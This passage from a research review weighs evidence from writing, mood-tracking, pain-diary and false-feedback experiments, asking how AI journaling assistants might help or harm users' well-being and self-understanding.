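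Still, the trial tests story-building more strictly than word counts do, because the researchers decided who would build a story. Building one gave no emotional protection to the people who were looking for a story, but it may have helped them physically. Blue (2017) reports in *Narrative Journaling May Help Heart's Health Post-Divorce* that Bourassa, Sbarra and colleagues later reanalysed the trial using measurements from 109 participants. Compared with both other groups about eight months after the writing, the story group had a lower heart rate and more variation between heartbeats, which doctors generally associate with good health. How much participants ruminated made no difference to these results. A person could therefore feel worse while their heart appeared to do better, and a study that measured only one of these would be misleading.

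A month-long trial with students suggests another distinction, between writing only about emotions and writing about both emotions and thoughts. Ullrich and Lutgendorf (2002), in *Journaling about stressful events*, randomly assigned 122 students to keep a journal about their emotions surrounding a stressful event, their emotions and thoughts about such an event, or events in the news. Students who wrote only about emotions reported more severe illness symptoms during the month than both other groups, apparently because they expressed more negative emotion. Those who also wrote about their thoughts became more aware of the benefits of the stressful event.

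That last result is one of the few in this literature that concerns what people believe about their lives. It doesn't show that the belief was accurate, since people can see benefits that aren't there. The result for emotion-only writing matters for tools like Mindsera, which detects and counts the emotions in a journal. If the display leads users to fill their entries with feelings and leave out how they interpret them, they would be doing the kind of writing that went badly.

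*Writing Yourself Well* (MacIsaac, Mushquash and Wekerle, 2022) cites two other trials, by Gortner, Rude and Pennebaker (2006) and Sloan and colleagues (2008), as evidence that people who ruminate a lot benefit from writing about past stressful events. In the trial by Gortner and colleagues, writing for 20 minutes on three consecutive days reduced depression six months later, and rumination also fell. In a related experiment by Klein and Boals, described in the 2026 review *Leisure Activities*, students who wrote about a negative personal experience had fewer intrusive thoughts afterwards than students who wrote about a positive or neutral one.

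These results are hard to reconcile with Sbarra's, but the participants were probably in different situations. People can brood habitually without dwelling on one particular question, whereas Sbarra's participants were trying to explain a loss from three months earlier. Writing might interrupt habitual brooding but still encourage the search for an explanation. None of the trials tested this directly. If this is right, a rumination questionnaire at sign-up would not be enough to identify which users an app should steer away from a painful topic. The app would also need information about whether a user had been asking the same question for weeks without finding an answer, which a journal might contain.

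### Analysing a good day

*The Costs and Benefits of Writing, Talking, and Thinking About Life's Triumphs and Defeats* (Lyubomirsky, Sousa and Dickerhoof, 2006) reports three experiments with students that tested whether insight into good days is harmless, as makers of reflective assistants tend to assume.

In the first experiment, the researchers assigned 60 students to write, talk into a tape recorder or think privately about the worst experience of their lives for 15 minutes on each of three days. Another 36 did nothing. Four weeks later, average life satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 4.81 for the writers, 4.76 for the talkers and 4.25 for those who had only thought about it. Students who had done nothing scored 4.67, which was not reliably different from the writers' score. So writing was better than thinking, but mainly because thinking had lowered life satisfaction. Typing out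 an argument may help someone who is already lying awake over it.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with the happiest event of the students' lives, the order reversed. Students who thought about the event privately averaged 4.97, those who wrote about it 4.33 and those who talked about it 3.86. The thinkers scored clearly higher than the talkers, but their lead over the writers fell just short of statistical significance. The groups did not differ in mood or health.

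To find the reason, Lyubomirsky and colleagues ran a third experiment, in which 112 students either wrote or thought about one of their happiest days for eight minutes on each of three days. Half replayed the day in detail, and the other half analysed step by step why and how it had happened. Four weeks later, the students who had written about the day, especially those who had analysed it, reported lower well-being and worse physical health than those who had replayed it. The researchers suggest that explaining a happy event makes it ordinary, and may also make people doubt that they deserved it.

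The prompts may have contributed to that result. One of the analysis questions was "What could you have done differently to change the course of the event?" That seems likely to produce regret about any event, and a gentler question might have done less harm. The third experiment also had no untreated group, so it is unclear how much analysing hurt and how much replaying helped.

The finding complicates Watkins's claim that generalising can help people after a success. Someone who concludes from a good evening that they are good company has generalised, but may not have analysed why the evening went well. In the diary example, an assistant could ask the writer what they cooked and what they talked about. If it asked why this evening went well when others had not, it would invite the kind of analysis that had the worst results in the third experiment, and would remind the writer of the unhappy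 evenings.

### Writing about an illness one does not have

In one experiment, writing a fictional story about chronic fatigue raised the number of symptoms people reported. Jelicic, Frederix and Merckelbach (2013), in *Writing about Chronic Fatigue Increases Somatic Complaints*, gave 51 healthy psychology students in Maastricht a two-page brochure on chronic fatigue syndrome, then randomly assigned them to three groups of 17. One group imagined having the illness and wrote about how it would affect a typical day. Another wrote the same kind of story about a close friend. The control group wrote about why they had chosen to study psychology. Everyone had up to 20 minutes to write and then filled in a symptom checklist.

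The researchers focused on 12 items about bodily complaints, such as sore muscles and heavy limbs. Students who wrote about having the illness themselves averaged 19.5, those who wrote about a friend averaged 18.6, and the control group averaged 13.9. The effect sizes calculated from the published figures are about 1.4 and 0.9, both large, although groups of 17 are too small for precise estimates. All three groups had read the brochure, so the difference came from the writing. The groups did not differ on depression, anxiety or the other psychological symptoms on the checklist.

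The checklist asked about the previous four weeks, which a 20-minute exercise could not have changed. The students must have remembered or interpreted ordinary sensations differently, or answered more freely after playing a part. Jelicic and colleagues favour the idea that writing about an illness activates a mental picture of it, which leads people to notice vague sensations that fit. The friend group's result supports this, because those students had not described themselves as ill.

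This is direct but limited evidence of symptom focus. The researchers measured symptoms only once, after the writing, because people who have already filled in a checklist tend to repeat their answers. They also didn't follow the students up, so the effect may have lasted only a few hours. Most diarists write about complaints they really have, so the more relevant case is probably someone who is often tired and whose assistant asks how the fatigue affected their day. That question is quite similar to the instruction in the experiment.

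People can also come to believe stories they made up. Jelicic and colleagues describe an experiment by Polage (2004), who had people invent accounts of childhood events that they had rated as unlikely to have happened to them. Between 10% and 16% later believed their inventions. The experiment concerned childhood events rather than personality traits, but it suggests that composing an account of oneself can make it more convincing, even if it is false.

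### Positive prompts on a phone

In classic trials, researchers tell people when to write and for how long. MacIsaac and colleagues came closer to ordinary journaling. They gave 152 Canadian undergraduates a phone app, JoyPop, and let them choose which features to use over 28 days. The app's journal offered 28 prompts, in random order, meant to encourage positive reflection. The app also had breathing exercises, mood ratings and a game resembling Tetris. Students filled in questionnaires at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks.

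Students who spent more time on the journal improved more in psychological well-being, which here covers personal growth, a sense of purpose and a feeling of control over one's life. This held after the researchers accounted for time spent on the rest of the app. But the link was reliable only among students who scored at least 46 on a questionnaire about how much they examine their own thoughts and feelings. The researchers describe these students as having average or higher self-reflection, although the cut-off was well below the average, so most of the students would have reached it. An apparent benefit for self-control disappeared once the analysis included the app's other features.

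The median student spent only two minutes and 17 seconds on the journal over the four weeks, about a seventh of the time they spent on the game. So little writing is unlikely to have changed anyone's sense of purpose. The study also had no control group, and students who were already improving may have felt more like writing.

The figures on who used the journal are perhaps more informative than the outcomes. The odds that a student ever wrote for at least 30 seconds were 75% higher for each additional point on a five-point rumination scale. People who ruminate may therefore be overrepresented among those who try a journaling app. Earlier research that MacIsaac and colleagues cite found that people who keep journals are more reflective than others, but are also more anxious and distressed and have less insight into their feelings. The distress could well have come first, since many people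 start a journal because something is wrong.

There is little evidence that positive prompts help these users. In a study by Toepfer and colleagues (2016), positive writing did not improve well-being among people high in rumination. A prompt about gratitude may be too far from what is on their minds to hold their attention.

### When someone writes back

In the classic procedure, nobody responds to what participants write. *Changes in language use mediate expressive writing's benefits* describes how researchers promise participants that their texts will remain confidential. In Lyubomirsky's first experiment, researchers collected the pages as soon as the 15 minutes were up. Nobody summarised the essays, pointed out a pattern in them or brought them up again a month later. Because these trials test only the writing, their small average effect is a poor guide to the effects of AI journals,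 where the generated text could add a benefit or a harm.

The findings about instructions carry over more readily to AI assistants. Every question from an assistant is also a writing instruction, and small changes of wording in these trials distinguished writing about emotions from writing about thoughts, and replaying an event from analyzing it. The findings about the amount of writing are harder to extrapolate. Reinhold and colleagues found that each extra session was associated with an added benefit of 0.03. At that rate, a month of daily entries would have an effect of about 0.9, but the trials averaged fewer than four sessions, too few to support that projection.

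In some internet-based writing therapies, such as the Dutch programme Interapy, a therapist reads each patient's essays and sends back comments and further instructions. Van Emmerik, Reijntjes and Kamphuis (2013) pooled studies of writing therapy for PTSD led by trained therapists. Reinhold and colleagues report that the average effect in that analysis was 0.81, with large improvements in both PTSD and depression. They suggest that professional feedback may explain why this is so much larger than the effect of writing alone.

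A comparison of treatments for trauma survivors, quoted by GoodTherapy, an online directory of therapists, gives a similar impression. Compared with being on a waiting list, plain expressive writing had an effect size of 0.43 and an enhanced version 0.81, about the same as psychotherapy at 0.78. GoodTherapy does not specify what the enhancement was. People who did neutral writing also did better than those on the waiting list, so some of the benefit may come from taking part in a study and having something to do.

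Factors other than feedback could explain the difference between 0.43 and 0.81. Patients with PTSD have more room to improve than students do. Therapists also choose the topics, set more structured tasks and give patients a reason to keep going. To isolate the effect of feedback, researchers would have to give everyone the same assignments and send replies to only half the participants. In a trial of an AI journal, a third group could receive a summary without advice.

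Even if therapists' replies clearly helped patients, replies from software might not. A therapist treating trauma reads an essay with a treatment plan in mind and can change the next assignment if the patient is getting worse, while automatic weekly summaries arrive whether or not the last one helped.

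## Trials of mood tracking and personal feedback

Before LLMs, researchers had people record their moods on phones and palmtop computers, and some then gave them charts of the patterns. Most used experience sampling, asking people several times a day how they felt and what they were doing. Researchers chose when the prompts arrived, so the record covered ordinary moments as well as bad ones, unlike a journal whose owner writes mostly on bad days.

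People in these studies might change because they keep rating themselves, or because of what they read in the charts. Some trials at least partly separate these two causes.

### Rating one's feelings seventy times a week

In *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life*, De Vuyst, Dejonckheere and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 90 students to three groups of 30 and prompted them by phone ten times a day for a week. One group rated ten positive states, such as cheerful and proud, and another rated ten negative ones, such as sad and hopeless. The control group rated states that were as unemotional as the researchers could find, including hunger, itching and the urge to urinate. The students answered 92% of the prompts, making an average of about 640 ratings each.

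Neither positive nor negative ratings rose or fell over the week. Depression scores fell slightly in all three groups by the end of the week and were back at their starting level a month later. Students who had rated their thirst showed the same drop, so the drop probably came from taking part in a study rather than from paying attention to emotions.

This is reassuring about healthy students over one week, but about little else. Their negative ratings averaged 13 out of 100, so they had little distress to dwell on. With two groups of 30, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the effect size was about 0.7 or more. Every student recorded something, so the effect of recording could not be compared with that of not recording.

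De Vuyst and colleagues cite earlier studies with conflicting results. Vachon and colleagues followed depressed patients who reported their symptoms for five months and saw no change in depression. Broderick and Vikingstad saw depression fall among rheumatology patients who reported pain and fatigue for 30 days. Conner and Reid had people report their happiness for two weeks. Those who seldom felt negative emotions became happier, while those who often felt them became less happy. De Vuyst's team found no similar split between students with high and low depression scores.

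The MoodMonitor trial came closest to the right comparison. Its protocol, *Reactivity to smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment of depressive symptoms (MoodMonitor)* (van Ballegooijen, Ruwaard and colleagues, 2016), describes a plan to recruit 160 people with mild to moderate depressive symptoms for a 12-week trial. One group would rate their mood on a phone, usually once a day, and another would rate their energy. Both could see their ratings on a graph. A third group would only fill in the depression questionnaires that everyone received at the start, after six weeks and after twelve.

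The protocol defines any effect between −0.25 and 0.25 as too small to matter. That margin is sensible for the whole field, but hard to meet with the roughly 40 people per group the researchers expected to finish. Assuming, as they did, a correlation of 0.65 between questionnaires, the 95% confidence interval at a single follow-up would run from about −0.33 to 0.33 even if two groups of that size ended with identical scores. That result would not rule out an effect they considered relevant.

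A Korean study had many more participants but no control group. Chung and Park (2026), in *Identifying Symptom Dynamics and Profiles of Subgroups at Risk for Major Depression*, asked adults to report once a day for two weeks which of 20 depressive symptoms they had. Severity scores fell from the first week to the second (d between 0.10 and 0.34), yet the estimated probability of reporting a symptom rose from 0.853 to 0.908. People may have felt better but become quicker to notice minor symptoms, or they may have got used to the questions. The researchers also excluded anyone who answered on fewer than seven days, which would have removed people who stopped early because the questions upset them.

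### More awareness, the same depression

In an Australian trial, young people who recorded their moods came to feel more aware of their emotions but did not become less depressed than a comparison group. *Self-monitoring Using Mobile Phones in the Early Stages of Adolescent Depression* (Kauer, Reid and colleagues, 2012) analysed 114 patients aged 14 to 24 with at least mild emotional problems. For two to four weeks, 68 patients recorded their mood and stress several times a day, along with everyday matters such as activities, sleep and diet. The other 46 recorded only the everyday matters. All of them then went over a summary of their own records with their family doctor.

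On a scale of emotional self-awareness from 0 to 132, the mood-tracking group's average rose from 61.6 at the start to 68.9 six weeks after the appointment, while the comparison group's rose from 61.1 to 62.2. The effect size was about 0.6 at the final check, when 82 of the 114 participants supplied scores. Average depression scores fell by 6.9 points on a 42-point scale in both groups. Brooding also declined in both, with no reliable difference between them, so there was no sign that recording mood several times a day led to rumination.

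Most of the gap in awareness developed after the young people had stopped recording. It grew from 1.6 points just after the doctor's appointment to 6.7 points six weeks later. Talking through a summary that included their moods may have mattered as much as recording them.

Kauer and colleagues argue that recording reduced depression indirectly, by raising awareness. People whose awareness rose more also improved more. But the confidence interval for this indirect effect ran from −5.596 to −0.003, which barely excludes zero. Both changes also happened over the same weeks, so recovering may have helped people understand their feelings, rather than the reverse.

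It is also unclear whether participants became better at recognising what they felt, because they rated their own awareness and nobody tested this ability. The researchers built the scale partly from the ten-item rumination questionnaire that Treynor and colleagues had divided into brooding and reflection, so a higher score could mean more self-analysis as well as more insight.

### Feedback on good moments

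The best result for feedback comes from a Dutch trial in which clinicians showed depressed patients when they had felt good. *A therapeutic application of the experience sampling method* (Kramer, Simons and colleagues, 2014) reported on 102 outpatients taking medication for depression. A palmtop device prompted patients in the feedback group ten times a day, three days a week, for six weeks. Each week they also met a psychologist or psychiatrist, who went over graphs of their data with them.

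*Experience Sampling-Based Personalized Feedback and Positive Affect* (Hartmann, Wichers and colleagues, 2015) describes those sessions in more detail. They lasted 49 minutes on average. In the first two weeks the graphs linked positive mood to the patient's activities, in the next two to daily events, and in the last two to the people they were with. Every session also compared changes in positive mood and depressive feelings over time.

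A second group made the same recordings but received no feedback. Instead, their weekly meeting was a standard interview about symptoms of depression. The control group continued with their usual treatment.

Six months later, depression in the feedback group had fallen 5.5 points further than in the control group, on a 52-point interview scale. The reported p-value of below 0.01 implies a 95% confidence interval no wider than about 1.3 to 9.7 points. Depression had also fallen 3.6 points further with feedback than in patients who recorded without it (p = 0.053), with an interval of roughly −0.1 to 7.2. The feedback itself therefore probably helped, but the evidence is borderline. If the six interviews about symptoms did the recording-only group any harm, that might account for some of the 3.6 points.

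The feedback did not clearly improve positive mood, although the researchers had expected it to work by teaching patients what made them feel good so that they would do more of it. Average positive mood, on a seven-point scale, rose by 0.3 points in the feedback group, 0.1 in the recording group and 0.2 in the control group, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that positive mood may have improved after they stopped measuring it, because the benefit for depression also took weeks to appear. Alternatively, nearly five hours with an attentive clinician may have helped for reasons unrelated to the graphs. But the meetings without feedback were only about ten minutes shorter, so time alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

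### Reports by email in ordinary care

A larger Dutch trial, ZELF-i, more closely resembled an AI journal because software produced most of the feedback and patients received it by email. *Self-monitoring and personalized feedback based on the experiencing sampling method* (Bastiaansen, Meurs and colleagues, 2018) describes the design. Patients answered questions on their phones five times a day for 28 days and received a weekly report. After receiving the fourth report, they discussed it with a research assistant.

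In one version, "Do", patients recorded their activities and how much they enjoyed them, and the reports linked these to positive mood. In the other, "Think", they recorded brooding, worry, pleasant and unpleasant events, and positive and negative thoughts, and the reports linked these to negative mood.

| | Kramer and colleagues | ZELF-i |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients** | 102 on medication, few of them in psychotherapy | 161 entering outpatient care; 97% had psychotherapy at some point |
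| **Recording** | 10 prompts a day, 3 days a week, for 6 weeks | 5 prompts a day for 28 days |
| **Feedback** | Six sessions with a psychologist or psychiatrist | Four emailed reports and one session with a research assistant |
| **Groups** | Feedback 33, recording only 36, usual care 33 | Do 55, Think 55, usual care 51 |
| **Depression over six months** | Lower with feedback than with usual care | No reliable difference |

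In ZELF-i, depression scores on a 30-item questionnaire fell by an average of 11 points over the study, about equally in all three groups. At first, the Think group improved 0.7 points a month more slowly than the control group (95% confidence interval about −1 to 2.5). For the Do group, the difference was 0.1 points a month. Neither version improved patients' relationships, functioning at work or sense of empowerment. Empowerment is the outcome closest to self-concept, because patients rate statements about their own strengths on the empowerment questionnaire.

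The feedback groups in the two trials improved by similar amounts, but the control groups differed. In the earlier trial, patients on medication alone barely changed, while the ZELF-i controls also improved, presumably because nearly all of them received psychotherapy. The ZELF-i researchers suggest that feedback and psychotherapy may help in some of the same ways, so that adding one to the other brings little benefit. If so, feedback might still help people without a therapist, who presumably include many users of AI journals. But the patients who benefited without psychotherapy had six long meetings with a professional. ZELF-i could not test whether emailed reports help people who have neither psychotherapy nor such meetings, because even patients on a waiting list often had other appointments.

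The fourth ZELF-i report contained the kind of pattern that AI journals advertise. For each patient, software estimated whether one thing tended to come before another, using a method called vector autoregression. In the Think version, this amounts to fitting an equation such as:

negative mood now = a + b × (negative mood at the last prompt) + c × (rumination at the last prompt) + error

If *c* is clearly above zero, rumination predicts worse mood three hours later, even after adjusting for mood at the earlier time. A second equation swaps the two variables to test whether low mood also predicts later rumination. Patients received this analysis only if they had answered at least 106 of the 140 prompts (more than 75%), and about half of those who stayed in the trial did so. An AI journal with eleven entries in a month, mostly from bad days, has far too little data for such an analysis, but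 an LLM could still confidently state what triggers the person's moods.

A third Dutch trial, Therap-i, makes the feedback part of therapy. Riese, von Klipstein and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized ESM monitoring and feedback to support psychological treatment for depression*, planned it for 100 patients whose depression had returned or had not responded to treatment. Patient, therapist and researcher write the diary questions together, based on the therapist's account of what keeps that patient depressed. The patient then answers them five times a day for eight weeks, and all three discuss the results on three occasions. In ZELF-i, 92% of patients intended to show their reports to a therapist, but only 57% had done so two months later. Therap-i also measures how patients understand their illness, which ZELF-i did not.

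### What patients thought they had gained

Patients liked the feedback more than the depression scores would suggest. Of those who completed ZELF-i, 86% would recommend it. They rated the reports at about 60 to 70 out of 100 for usefulness and clarity, and the conversation with the research assistant at about 80. People may be reluctant to call something useless after spending a month on it, but insight could also have value that a depression questionnaire doesn't measure.

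The ZELF-i protocol quotes one enthusiast, Peter Groot, who monitored his moods and wrote, "I now look at my own mood swings in a different way." He found his gloomy periods easier to accept and felt less controlled by them. Although this is only one man's account, it describes the kind of change in self-understanding that makers of reflective assistants hope for.

The review *Smartphone-Based Monitoring of Objective and Subjective Data in Affective Disorders* describes interviews that Saunders and colleagues held with 21 people who had tracked their moods by phone. Sixteen said the tracking had given them more insight into their illness. Half said identifying their feelings better had improved their mood, and half had changed their behaviour, usually by exercising more.

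These reports cannot show whether the insight was correct. Experience sampling would make this unusually easy to check, because researchers could compare what patients believe about their moods, before and after reading their feedback, with a record of up to 140 moments. The closest result is from a reanalysis of the Kramer trial, in which Widdershoven and colleagues found that patients who had recorded their moods became better at distinguishing one emotion from another.

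### Daily monitoring in bipolar disorder

Some of the trials that raise concern about harm involved people with bipolar disorder, who have episodes of both depression and mania. In the Danish MONARCA trial, patients used a phone app every day for six months to record their mood, sleep, medication, activity, irritability, stress and personal warning signs. They could see graphs of the results, and a nurse contacted them if they seemed to be getting worse. *Distant mood monitoring for depressive and bipolar disorders* reports that the control group received phones without the app.

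Patients who monitored themselves tended to have worse depressive symptoms than the controls, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Mood Monitoring, Mood Tracking, and Ambulatory Assessment Interventions* (Astill Wright, Shajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result in a second trial, which used a later version of the system. That trial had 129 patients, lasted nine months and added automatic data on phone use, steps and location, which some AI journals now collect too. Two results in the same direction are slightly stronger evidence than one, but the same research group ran both trials with much the same system.

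Astill Wright and colleagues pooled these with other trials that lasted at least three months. In bipolar disorder, the average effect was −0.08 on depression (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.15) and −0.16 on mania (−0.34 to 0.01), where negative numbers favour monitoring. For people with depression alone, the average effect across two trials was −0.25 after a year (−0.49 to 0.00). On average, monitoring seems to do little harm and may help slightly.

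But every programme in the analysis included something besides monitoring, such as nurse outreach, coaching or exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, so no trial compared mood tracking alone with no tracking. The two bipolar trials that reported improvements in depression, by Gliddon and colleagues and by Goulding and colleagues, both taught patients how to manage their condition. That teaching could have outweighed a small harm from the tracking, just as the nurse's calls in MONARCA might have prevented a larger harm.

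Some patients told researchers that monitoring helps them catch a relapse early, while others said it reminds them of their mood problems and makes them feel worse. Few of the trials counted such complaints. Of the three depression trials in the review, only the one by Tonning and colleagues reported adverse effects. Three patients in that trial found the monitoring stressful and one found it unhelpful.

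### Pain diaries after an injury

Robert Ferrari, a doctor in Alberta, has the strongest evidence that recording symptoms can do harm. He and Russell first asked healthy women to keep a symptom diary for two weeks. Afterwards, the women recalled symptoms on 2.6 of the previous 14 days, with an average intensity of 5.1 out of 10. Both figures were nearly double those from before the diary. Women who kept no diary showed no reliable change.

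He then tried diaries with patients. In *Effect of a pain diary use on recovery from acute whiplash injury*, Ferrari and Louw (2013) randomly assigned 60 people who had been in a car collision within the past week to keep a pain diary or not. The diary group only had to rate their pain each evening for four weeks, from 1 (minimal or no pain) to 10 (barely tolerable). Two months after the diaries ended, the researchers asked everyone, "Do you feel you have recovered from your injuries?" In the diary group, 16 of 27 said yes (59%), compared with 25 of 29 in the control group (86%), a difference of 27 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 5 to 49).

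*Effect of a pain diary use on recovery from acute low back sprain* (Ferrari, 2014) repeated the design with 62 patients and got almost the same result. Fifteen of 29 diary keepers (52%) felt recovered, compared with 23 of 29 controls (79%), a difference of 28 percentage points (interval 4 to 51).

These are very large effects for recording one number a day, and there are reasons to distrust them. If all the missing diary keepers had recovered and none of the missing controls had, neither result would be statistically significant (p = 0.081 and 0.07). Ferrari recruited the patients for both trials from one clinic, in overlapping months, and followed them up there. He had predicted the result, and the outcome was based on a single question to patients, who knew whether they had kept a diary. Only about 60% of the diary groups handed in their diaries. An independent team would need to replicate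 the finding before the size of the effect could be trusted.

The outcome is still interesting because "I have recovered" is a statement about oneself. The returned whiplash diaries showed pain easing over the four weeks. Ferrari and Louw suggest that by three months both groups may have been in similar pain, but that the diary keepers noticed it more and so did not consider themselves recovered. If so, rating their pain for a month changed whether people saw themselves as injured, and the change was still present two months after they stopped.

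### Why a pain score might do more harm than a mood score

One explanation, which Ferrari himself offers, is that recovery from a sprain depends partly on ceasing to notice it, and a patient who must score their pain every evening has to look for it. Moods, by contrast, vary throughout the day and people don't expect to stop having them, so a prompt may well arrive when someone feels fine.

The scales also differ. A patient can record a pleasant afternoon on a mood scale, but the best they can record in a pain diary is little or no pain, and the feedback in the Kramer trial directed attention to positive moods. These differences cannot be the whole explanation, because De Vuyst's students rated only negative states for a week without getting worse, although they were healthy and had no injury to monitor.

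Ferrari suggests that being told to track pain may itself affect recovery, even in patients who keep the diary incompletely or only briefly. A patient whose doctor asks for a pain diary a few days after a collision could reasonably infer that the doctor expects the pain to last. Patients with long-standing depression, by contrast, already know they are ill, and in most of the mood trials they were also getting treatment. An AI journal that offers daily tracking when a user first mentions poor sleep might similarly give the impression that the problem will last.

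There may also be no real difference between the mood and pain results. The mood trials measured average scores on long questionnaires, while the pain trials used a yes-or-no question, where a slight shift in perception can change the answer. Broderick and Vikingstad's rheumatology patients reported their pain and fatigue for a month and their depression fell, so recording symptoms does not always have bad effects. However, the researchers did not ask the patients whether they felt recovered.

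### Harm that disappears in the average

None of the mood trials was large enough to show whether tracking harms a minority of users. If tracking made 10% of people worse by a full standard deviation, a severe effect, and did nothing to the rest, the average effect would be 0.1 standard deviations. A trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. The eight trials that Astill Wright and colleagues reviewed had 1,230 participants in total. If another 20% of users improved by half a standard deviation, the average effect would be zero, and comparing averages would not reveal the harm however large the trial was.

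The pooled results don't rule out that some patients got worse. For bipolar depression, the confidence interval included a harmful effect as large as 0.15 standard deviations, which would be the average effect if 15% of patients got worse by a full standard deviation and the others stayed the same.

In ZELF-i, four of the 55 patients in the Think group (7%, with a confidence interval of about 2% to 18%) stopped because answering the questions had negative effects on them. Nobody in the Do group gave that reason. The difference could easily be chance (p is about 0.12), but it is in the direction you would expect from rumination research, because patients in the Think group were asked several times a day how much they had been brooding and worrying.

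The people most at risk may never have entered these trials, though they can still use an AI journal. About half of the eligible patients did not take part in ZELF-i, and the bipolar trials excluded anyone in the middle of a major episode.

Researchers could look for harm directly by counting how many people in each group get clearly worse. They would need about 430 people per group to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 5%. That is a large number for a clinic, but a company with tens of thousands of users could run such a trial by turning on weekly summaries for a random half of those who agreed to take part.

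## Experiments with false feedback about oneself

In the mood-tracking trials, patients received accurate charts of their own answers. An LLM's summary of a journal may be less accurate. It can turn "a bit tired" into "exhausted", or attribute a friend's worry to the writer. The harm depends on whether the writer notices the mistake, and on what they come to believe if they don't. Psychologists have studied both questions by giving people false feedback, which is information about themselves that experimenters have secretly altered.

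### Two points added to a symptom

The experiment closest to an AI journal took place at Maastricht University. In *Worsening of Self-Reported Symptoms Through Suggestive Feedback* (van Helvoort, Otgaar and Merckelbach, 2020), 80 students rated how often they had experienced 39 symptoms in the past year, such as tension, chills and sleepiness, from 0 (never) to 5 (very often). A computer program then appeared to analyse their answers and displayed their scores for six random symptoms. Four scores were correct, but the researchers had raised the other two by two points. The experimenter read the scores aloud and asked the students to write about recent occasions when they had had these symptoms. The students then filled in the whole checklist again.

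Forty-nine students accepted both inflated scores, or at least did not object to them. Of these, 35 (71%) wrote explanations that fitted the inflated score instead of the one they had given. On the second checklist, the 49 students' ratings rose sharply for the two inflated symptoms but only moderately for the correctly reported ones. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Misleading Feedback Could Make Psychological Symptoms Worse*, they ended up nearly a point higher on the inflated symptoms than the 25 students who had rejected at least one score.

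The reported figures imply that the researchers analysed only 74 of the 80 students. The 49 acceptors and 25 rejecters add up to 74, and the reported acceptance rate of 66% is 49 out of 74. The abstract does not account for the other six students. Even if all six had objected, 61% of the 80 would have accepted both errors.

Van Helvoort's team took unusual care to rule out politeness as the reason students accepted false scores. They presented the program as an algorithm still in development, encouraged students to raise concerns about the results, and reacted with surprise and appreciation when a student rejected a score. Most students still challenged neither error, which suggests that a disclaimer like the one the Child Mind Institute gives its users may not be enough to get people to question mistakes.

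The gap between acceptors and rejecters probably overstates the effect, because the students sorted themselves into those groups. Someone unsure how often they get chills is more likely to accept a wrong score, and also more likely to give a different answer a few minutes later. The comparison between symptoms with inflated scores and those with correct scores is more reliable, since the symptoms to inflate were chosen at random. The moderate rise in symptoms with correct scores may have come from writing about them. Jelicic and colleagues found that students' reports of bodily symptoms rose after they wrote about chronic fatigue.

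The students may also have simply remembered the number on the screen, because they completed everything in one session. In an earlier study, *Misinformation increases symptom reporting*, Merckelbach, Jelicic and Pieters (2011) told 78 students that they had rated two symptoms higher than they really had, and 63% did not notice. A week later, the students who had not noticed rated the same symptoms higher than they had at first. Students who had noticed the change did not adopt it, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Many Explanations for Why Patients Overreport Their Symptoms*. Few people would remember one questionnaire answer for a week, so this is better evidence that the students' beliefs about themselves had changed.

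In an experiment from *The residual effect of feigning* (2011), researchers in the same field had also asked 28 students to explain symptoms they had never reported. Scientific American's *Self-Fulfilling Fakery* gives the example of a student whose score for poor concentration had been changed from 0 to 2, and who blamed too much coffee or nerves about exams. The student was presumably using real circumstances to justify a false score.

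People accept exaggeration more readily than understatement. In *Symptom self-reports are susceptible to misinformation* (2018), researchers raised one of each student's symptom ratings and lowered another. About 82% of the 60 students accepted the raised rating and 67% accepted the lowered one. They also made up reasons for the raised rating more often (27% against 8%). When 55 of them returned some days later, their answers tended to shift toward the raised rating, while the evidence for a shift toward the lowered one was less clear. Even if an AI tool overstated and understated symptoms equally, its users could therefore come to report more symptoms.

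In a second experiment in the same paper, the researchers used a subtler falsehood, telling 50 students that a slight majority of their peers regularly had certain symptoms. When the students repeated the checklist, their ratings fell for the other symptoms but not for these. An app could have a similar effect by telling someone that most users feel anxious on Sunday evenings.

### Explaining an answer one did not give

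Psychologists use the term "choice blindness" for this failure to notice a switched answer. In the original experiment, people picked the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used a card trick to hand them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People caught only 13% of the switches at the time, according to a later account by Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*.

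Accepting a false answer can also change what people later remember. Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping and asked how far they agreed with 20 statements about it, such as that the older man wore glasses. An experimenter secretly altered three of each person's answers using hidden stickers, and a colleague then asked the person to justify them. People corrected 61% of the alterations and accepted 39%. In a second questionnaire a few minutes later, 68% of the accepted answers had moved towards the alteration, while 19% of the unaltered answers had changed at all. Even when people had corrected an alteration, 64% of their corrected marks were closer to the false answer than the original mark had been.

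People are much harder to fool about their own conduct than about their symptoms. Stille and colleagues cite an experiment by Sauerland and colleagues, who altered people's answers about rules they had broken. Participants accepted only 10% of the changes. The experimenter took the questionnaire out of the room for ten minutes, which may have made participants suspicious, but the difference from the results for symptoms is still large. People know whether they have ever shoplifted but have only a rough idea of how often they felt tense last year. Similarly, a journal user would probably object if a summary put their wedding in the wrong year, but might not if it changed "uneasy" to "anxious".

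Explicitly warning people that some of their answers were altered can help them recall the originals. Sagana and colleagues had 88 people rate how likeable 20 faces looked on a ten-point scale, then altered three ratings by three points. Participants missed 59% of the changes according to the count in the paper's results, although the abstract gives 41%. The researchers then told participants that some ratings had been altered, without saying which, and asked them to recall their original ratings. Participants gave the false rating in only 3% of cases and came within a point of their original in about 85%, but their answers still shifted slightly in the direction of the change.

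These were strangers' faces, and some people may have rated them afresh instead of remembering. But the result suggests that knowing the program had been wrong, as Sagana's participants did, affects people differently from a general disclaimer that it might be, like the one van Helvoort's students had.

Beliefs about one's abilities may be harder to undo. In 1975 Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them invented scores. They then admitted that the scores had nothing to do with the students' performance. Students who had received high scores still rated themselves as better at the task than those who had received low ones. A person who has been told that they are perceptive can think of other evidence for it, and still has that evidence after learning that the score was invented. The difference largely disappeared when the researchers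 also explained how a discredited belief can persist.

### False readings from a watch

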